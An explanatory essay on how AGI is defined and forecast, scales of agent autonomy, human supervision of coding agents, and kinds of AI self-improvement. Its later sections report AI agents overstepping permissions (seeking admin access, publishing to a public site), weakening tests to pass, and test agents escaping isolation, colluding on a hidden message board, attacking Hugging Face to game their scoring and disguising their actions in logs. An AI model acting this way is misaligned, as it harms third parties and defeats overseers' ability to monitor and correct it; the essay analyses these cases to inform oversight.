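The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

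With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed each level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and acknowledges that this did not hold for Astra. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize writes that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

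Even so, ARC Prize writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of that range. When it launched the test, before seeing Astra's results, the foundation warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open whether Astra meets the definition in ways nobody has tested.

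### AGI since 2023, or not yet

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks Brockman's announcement came several years late. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he tells the science writer George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. To predict the next word, a model has to learn grammar and a lot about the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

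One objection is that language and reasoning are separate in people, since some people with brain damage lose the ability to understand or speak words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation. His definition is consistent, but it requires so little performance that even the first large language models, which were barely articulate, count as AGI.

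Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI early on, sets a much stricter standard. He says a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It should be more compact than a person, and learn and reason better after reading far less. This is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, but ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by counting moves, so Astra can beat people on that test and still fail Bach's standard.

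Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and says it does nothing he could not do himself, though it does it faster. He also says it lacks a creative spark, so he evidently does not think it matches him in everything. If it could do everything he can, and faster, it would be close to what Bostrom called a speed superintelligence.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus's early comments on the model itself, Astra, were more favourable. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by the forum user gleem, quotes him as saying that multiple reports suggest "a genuine advance".

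Forrester, a research firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He helped develop the definition with ten cognitive domains but later turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas similarly criticizes people who now say "AGI" when they mean something superhuman. The criticism of Marcus may be fair, but returning to the ten domains would not obviously make Astra an AGI. That definition requires a system to retain what it learns, and Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the notation Astra invents for one game is lost afterwards.

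| Standard | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks through language (Agüera y Arcas) | AGI, like the models of 2023 | Breadth is enough |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | AGI, in Brockman's personal view | The definition comes with no test |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown | Demonstrations cover a small part of paid work |
| Median skilled adult in most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | There is no agreed list of tasks |
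| Any human skill, acquired as efficiently as people acquire it (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The evidence covers one kind of game |
| Full marks in ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | It does not seem to retain what it learns |
| Better learning from far less data and computing (Bach) | Not AGI | Its training was OpenAI's largest ever |

Huxiu argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, since a system that had really crossed the threshold would end the dispute. This does not follow, because there is more than one threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

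### Uneven capability

People disagree this much about whether AGI has arrived partly because AI systems' abilities are very uneven. A person who can solve a famous mathematics problem can usually also learn a simple game. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines. Yet it scored only 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve. Part of that weakness came from the harness, as the tripled scores show, so a low score can make a system look more uneven than it is.

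Astra has a similar profile. It helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Evidence that the newest models fall below ordinary people is weaker. Walsh strongly expects someone to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't, but he isn't citing a test result. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco run by an AI on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in four months. A single case proves little, and new shops run by people lose money too, but most trainee managers would know to pay the rent.

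*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI is in a sense already smart enough for most office jobs, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. According to the post, AI is held back because it gets confused, makes things up, has a poor grasp of its situation and is bad at pursuing goals on its own.

When AI is much better at some tasks than others, it can meet a definition of AGI that requires most tasks decades before it meets one that requires every task. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, and AI matches people at 60 of them in 2026, 95 in 2030 and all 100 only in 2050. AGI then arrives in 2026 under the first definition and in 2050 under the second. Two forecasters could give those dates even if they agreed about everything that will happen.

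### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers about human-level AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

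The gap has appeared in every edition. The dates below are those by which respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Taken literally, the two definitions should produce the opposite result, with a date for occupations no later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, called the questions "logically similar", although the answers were 77 years apart. The wording must therefore have influenced what respondents imagined.

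One possibility is that "occupation" makes people think of workers losing their jobs, which can happen long after the technology exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the occupation estimate as one that requires economic deployment. But the definition on the AI Impacts wiki requires only that such machines "could be built". If a specialist review reads deployment into the question, respondents may well have done so too. Another possibility is that "every task" brings to mind short, well-defined exercises, while "every occupation" brings to mind surgeons and teachers.

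Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate. It finds that the task dates have received far more publicity than the occupation dates, which makes arrival seem earlier to the public than the full survey supports. Merging the two sets of dates prevents selective quotation, but it also averages answers to questions that respondents apparently understood very differently.

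The most recent edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, the same month as Astra. The researchers had answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, so the survey was not a response to Astra. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The survey's analysts do not know why the gap between tasks and occupations remains so large, at 56 years.

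A newer poll had very different results. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. These researchers had seen almost two more years of progress, but the poll also had a much smaller sample and used a definition of AGI that is easier to meet. The poll cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

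### Separating the definition from the forecaster

How AGI is defined affects when forecasters expect it. In late July 2026, the median date on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" one. Both questions use fixed lists of abilities, and the harder list includes robotics. The four-year gap therefore comes mostly from the criteria, although the two groups of forecasters are not exactly the same.

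*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026 that used a much more demanding standard. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

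These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. Multiplying this by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). By these estimates, AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

In the same survey, the median expert expected that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The 2030 and 2050 forecasts came from the same panel at the same time, so the 20-year gap comes from asking about one kind of work rather than every non-physical occupation. The answer also depended on who was asked, with superforecasters giving 2028 for the software question and members of the public giving 2037.

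Definitions explain much of the spread in forecasts, but far from all of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### What the dates mean for precautions

The table lists the date by which each milestone has even odds of being reached. The last column is a rough judgement of which precautions could be ready in time.

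| Date | Milestone | Source | Time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | Safeguards that exist or are nearly ready |
| 2032 | "General" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | New laws and trained inspectors, if work starts now |
| 2034 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | Much the same, with little room for delay |
| 2042 | Every task | AI Impacts, December 2024 | New safety research, and rules based on it |
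| 2050, if before 2100 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | The same, with time to test and revise the rules |
| 2098 | Every occupation | AI Impacts, December 2024 | Gradual changes to schools, pensions and taxes |

Planning for the median date would be a mistake, because there is an even chance that the milestone comes sooner. In 2023, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Someone who accepts their median therefore still has a reason to prepare now if the harm could be severe. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which governments prepare for a serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing in advance which events should trigger a change of plan, such as an AI completing a several-week software project on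 its own.

The relevant date also depends on the type of harm. Mass unemployment requires employers to use the technology. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does at least half of them. Misuse and loss of control could happen without this delay, since one system at one company could be enough.

Those two risks can also arise before AGI. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for further safety tests and limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. These precautions were already necessary in September 2026, regardless of how AGI is defined.

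## What does acting without human supervision mean?

OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity concerns attacks that a model can carry out without step-by-step human guidance. Guiding each step is only one way to supervise. A manager who no longer reads every email an employee sends or receives may still set targets, review monthly figures and have the power to dismiss the employee. The phrase "without human supervision" combines five separate questions: who sets the goal, who approves each step, who watches, who can stop the system, and who may change it.

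### A repair overnight

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. At 6 p.m. an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the fault, then goes home. Companies already work this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and people review their finished changes in the morning.

- **Who sets the goal?** The engineer does, but only in outline. The agent chooses the smaller goals along the way, such as reproducing the double charge before it searches the payment code. It also has to interpret the request. If it treats "fix the fault" as "make the automated tests pass", it could weaken the tests and leave customers paying twice.
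- **Who approves each step?** No person does while the engineer is asleep. The shop can let the agent do whatever its account allows, limit it to a copy of the software, or have a second program check each command.
- **Who watches?** A log may record every step, but if nobody reads it until morning, it only helps to explain what went wrong. An alarm that wakes somebody can prevent some of the damage.
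- **Who can stop it?** The engineer could do so from a phone, and so could a colleague on the night shift who has the authority and knows there is a reason. They also have to be quick, because halting the agent after it has paid out 10,000 mistaken refunds does not bring the money back.
- **Who may change it?** The engineer can rewrite the agent's instructions and permissions, and the model's developer can retrain it. The agent may be able to change itself too, if the file that lists its permissions is one of the files it can edit.

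The shop can be strict on one of these points and lax on another. If the agent works only on a copy, and the engineer reads every change before it reaches customers, the agent can run all night without approval and still be well supervised.

### Three scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The car industry later adopted a scale from 0 to 5 for self-driving vehicles.

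Three recent scales do something similar for AI in general. Morris and colleagues describe the AI's role in the work, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the role left to the user. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving scale to grade how much a system can do without its principal, the person or group it works for.

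| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: a person does everything | No such level | None: acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | Tool: automates minor parts of a task that a person controls | Operator: plans and decides, with help on request | Restricted: does one automated task |
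| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Partial: does several tasks while the principal stays ready to take over |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Intermediate: does most tasks, but needs input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: leads, while a person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Approver: steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | High: does everything in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
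| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: can read the log and use an emergency off-switch | Full: does everything without oversight or control |

The labels are easy to mix up. Morris and colleagues' "consultant" is the AI, while Feng and colleagues' "consultant" is the user.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that does the overnight repair must be at level 4 or 5, because agents at lower levels need an engineer who is awake. A level 4 agent that needs a password at two in the morning asks for one. A level 5 agent has nobody to ask, so it keeps trying solutions or looks for a way around the obstacle.

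The three versions of level 5 differ on who can stop the system. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI acts in line with people's intentions and can tell when to consult them. Feng and colleagues let the user only watch the system and switch it off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level has no oversight, and they consider it undesirable in most cases. So "fully autonomous" can describe a trustworthy assistant or a system that nobody controls. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, citing work from 2025. Whether that is still true depends on the scale, since an agent that runs all night with only a log and an off-switch would qualify under Feng and colleagues' definition.

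In that definition, Feng and colleagues also count an AI as a possible "user", since one agent can give work to another. An agent that checks every decision with a second program therefore has low autonomy on their scale, even if no person supervises either. To find out how much human supervision there is, one has to follow the chain of requests back to a person.

Autonomy alone also does not show how much damage an agent could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade three more properties: generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the agent can pursue directly, through goals that it has to break into parts, to goals that it generates itself. Efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings, and it depends on both the agent's means and its environment:

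| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment (people must act on the output) | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A repair agent that works on a test copy of the shop belongs in the matrix's first column. An agent working on the live shop does not fit any column well, because it can charge customers' cards without a human intermediary and without touching a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and expect it to need adjustment. A more serious problem is that simulated environments get low ratings because their boundaries are supposed to contain the agent's effects, so the rating is wrong if the agent gets out.

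### Part of AGI, or a choice about how to use it?

OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous systems". Morris and colleagues disagree, writing that levels of autonomy are "unlocked, but not determined by" progress in capability. Better systems make more autonomy possible, and designers and users then decide how much to allow. Their example is a car that can drive itself anywhere, which people may still want to drive themselves to teach a learner, or because bad weather has stopped the sensors from working.

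Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability even more sharply, treating autonomy as a decision that developers make. They point out that a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone if its task is simple enough.

There is a good argument for the Charter's position, though. Much of what employers pay for is deciding what to do next, noticing mistakes and getting unstuck. A system that relies on a person for all of this does not really do the job, however well it performs each step. Morris and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs.

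Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "autonomous". The word can mean that a system is able to work alone or that people allow it to. A pilot, for example, may be able to land in thick fog even if the airline forbids it. The ability is a property of the system, so it can reasonably be part of a definition of AGI. Permission depends on the operator, and it would be odd for a definition to require it, because a company could then stop its system from being an AGI just by requiring human approval for its actions.

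The two meanings are hard to separate in a test. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it fails, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. But an agent that fails alone may be too weak to finish, or it may be capable but designed to stop and ask. The pass mark cannot distinguish these cases, although the second agent needs only a change of settings, not better abilities.

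Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks to approve is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Only a small change of settings separates the two. How much the click protects depends on whether the user thinks before clicking, and researchers have now measured this.

### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. The researchers timed each "turn", which starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. In early autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, though it then fell somewhat.

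The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers from this that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But users were also bringing different tasks and the product was improving, and a faster model makes turns shorter even if people trust it more.

People also supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may have had harder tasks, which need more correction.

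Data from businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's models are less reassuring. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to check. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. This is useful, but it leaves the agent to judge when a person should get involved, and an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

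In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw for individual steps, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People seem to think about a plan, which they can understand and discuss, but click through a long series of technical commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved it, and gave the same commands to "auto mode", a program that checks an agent's actions.

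| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking a person if the program blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

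The experiment is strong evidence that constant approval is poor supervision, but it probably exaggerates people's carelessness, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that people stop paying attention when they have to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

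For many programmers, a program now approves each step an agent takes. People still set the program's rules and can remove it. Before this change, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Anyone assessing how an agent is supervised has to ask who is allowed to change these settings, as well as what they are today.

### Why a time horizon is not a running time

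The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was nearly five hours. Estimates for newer models are much longer.

The five hours in Opus 4.5's 50% horizon are the time a person would need for the task, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. They do not mean that the model could work unsupervised for five hours. It might finish the same task in 20 minutes or take all night. A 50% horizon also means that the model fails at half the tasks of that length, so an engineer who leaves it a five-hour repair overnight has an even chance of finding the fault unfixed.

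Running time can also be much longer than the horizon. An agent that checks once a minute whether a website is working, and sends a message if it is not, might run for a year without anyone directing it. Yet each check requires very little ability and would take a person a minute. In Anthropic's data, routine checks of this kind scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk.

Anthropic compares METR's five-hour horizon with its own figure for the longest turns, about 42 minutes at the time. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, because METR tests models in idealised conditions, where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no real consequences. Anthropic still concludes that together the figures suggest people allow models less latitude than they could handle. The comparison adds little support for this, because a model that took 42 minutes to finish tasks that take people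 five hours would produce the same figures even if its users already gave it all the freedom it could use. The smooth growth in turn length is better evidence.

### Autonomy that a system takes

Running time and approval rates measure the autonomy people grant a system. A system can also take autonomy by exceeding what people have allowed. Feng and colleagues touch on this when they ask how a misaligned agent might exploit an inattentive user to gain more freedom. But their scale, like the other two, rates the autonomy a system has been given and assumes the system stays within it.

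Agents sometimes overstep in small ways during ordinary work. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing information and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to put the report on a public website. Auto mode blocked both actions. In each case, the agent met an obstacle to its task and tried a solution that nobody had authorised, which required neither hostility nor even a wish for more power.

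Something similar happened on a far larger scale in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models, running with reduced safeguards, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal research model that, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

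Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests.

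People had set the goal, but badly. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated the early explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

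A system can recognise a limit and still not respect it. Agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent refused, and its reasoning, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called another agent's activity malicious.

No person was approving individual steps, which is normal in a test of what agents can do alone. Supervision depended on the barriers and on someone noticing if they failed. People did notice, several times:

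| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models in testing reach the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
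| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. Until OpenAI found out, an off-switch would have been useless because its staff did not know they needed to use one.

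Supervision was difficult even after the agents had finished. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and METR says they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though all the examples the investigators saw were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood member of the team, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were instead trying to deceive the scoring program. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a log is a poor tool for supervision if the system it describes can alter it.

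The investigators agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong calls the terms extremely restrictive and wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US board that investigates plane crashes. These limits matter most for the question of who was watching, because the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

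The incident was not typical of agents at work. The models had been told to attack software, their safeguards were weaker than usual, and the main model was never meant for the public. An agent asked to repair a shop's checkout is unlikely to attack another company. But the incident shows that an instruction to stay inside a test environment can fail at the same time as the barriers around it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, the agents belonged in the "simulated" column until they escaped the test environment.

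Tests outside OpenAI have also gone wrong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many other runs passed without trouble, but these cases make it harder to blame everything on one company's model or carelessness. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by outsiders.

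In its technical report, OpenAI promises better containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company will restrict network access during tests and, CyberScoop reports, alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. That would have been early enough in July, when more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the attack. But the evaluation went ahead despite the alert of 27 June, 11 days before the main board existed. The Next Web says that alert came from agents already using an improvised message board. Faster alerts will help only if the person who receives them has the authority and the will to stop the test.

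## What counts as learning and self-improvement?

If the overnight repair agent edits its own permissions, it changes itself but does not necessarily improve, since wider permissions do not make it better at finding faults. People use "learning" and "self-improvement" for at least six processes, which the table lists roughly from the smallest change to the largest. The last column shows what the "self" is in each case.

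| Step | What changes | The "self" that improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adapting within one session | The text the model is working from | The running system, until the session ends |
| 2. Keeping a memory | Stored notes | The running system, if the notes count as part of it |
| 3. Updating the model after deployment | The numbers that make up the model | The running system |
| 4. Rewriting the software around a fixed model | Tools, instructions and working methods | The running agent, or a modified copy of it |
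| 5. Doing part of the research | The company's next models | The laboratory, including its staff |
| 6. A closed loop with no human work | Each new model in turn | A line of successors |

A system does not have to go through these steps in order. For example, a company can have AI do a large part of its research even if none of the models involved change after release.

### Sessions and memories

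Suppose the repair agent discovers one evening that the shop's automated tests only run with an extra setting. It uses the setting for the rest of the night, but the model has not changed. Instead, the software includes the discovery in the text it sends to the model with each request, and the model's output depends on that text. Researchers call this in-context learning. The text is gone when the session ends, so the agent has to discover the setting again the next night.

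This can be a powerful kind of learning. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games this way, and its score rose sharply when the harness preserved more of its reasoning. But such learning is hardly self-improvement, because the system starts each session no better than it started the last.

The agent keeps the discovery by writing the setting into a memory file, which the software adds to the text at the start of the next session. Whether this is continual learning depends on what counts as the system. The model itself has learned nothing, which is why Reynolds regards this kind of memory as fake. But the shop's agent now does the job faster than it did yesterday, and it will still do so next month. If the system includes its files, it has acquired knowledge after deployment.

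Notes seem to work better for facts than for skills. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, played a complex board game and could write down the lessons they drew from it. They had not improved after 30 trials.

Files also preserve only part of what an agent has built up during a session. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' own experiments, a software fault reset the agent's session 14 times. Each time, the agent lost its context and had to resume from its project files and a short summary of the error.

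### Changing the model itself

A system could keep a skill without notes if its weights, the numbers that make up the model, changed as it worked. Narrow programs have done this for decades. For example, a spam filter learns after deployment if it adjusts whenever its user marks a message as junk.

A large language model usually keeps the same weights until its developer releases a new version. One reason is that training on new material can make a model worse at tasks it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Another is that safety tests apply only to the weights tested, so a model that changed every day would have to be retested each time.

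In 2025 researchers at MIT introduced self-adapting language models, or SEAL, in which a model produces its own training material. In one of their experiments, the model learned facts from short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A training program adjusts the model's weights using the self-edit.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
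4. If the answers improve, the training program rewards the model for that self-edit, so that it writes more like it.

The model therefore learns both the content of the passages and how to write text that is good to learn from. SEAL comes closest to the literal meaning of "self-improvement", because the model that writes the training text is the one whose weights change. But the researchers chose the passages, the questions and the reward. SEAL did not solve forgetting either, since the model got worse on earlier passages as it learned from later ones.

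A company can also train its next model on users' conversations with the current one. The product then improves through use, but the company makes the improvements, and they appear in a new model rather than the current one.

### Software that rewrites itself

The idea of a program that rewrites its own code is older than modern language models. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that works on a task while also searching for proofs about its own code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it can be expected to do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls it the first concept of a "fully self-referential solver" and says that a feasible version could not be built until agents based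 on language models arrived.

The proof protects the machine from harmful changes as long as its assumptions about the world are correct, but such a proof is hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that receives an additional tool for running tests. Although the tool looks like an obvious improvement, it may work well in one set-up and confuse the agent in another. In practice, nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

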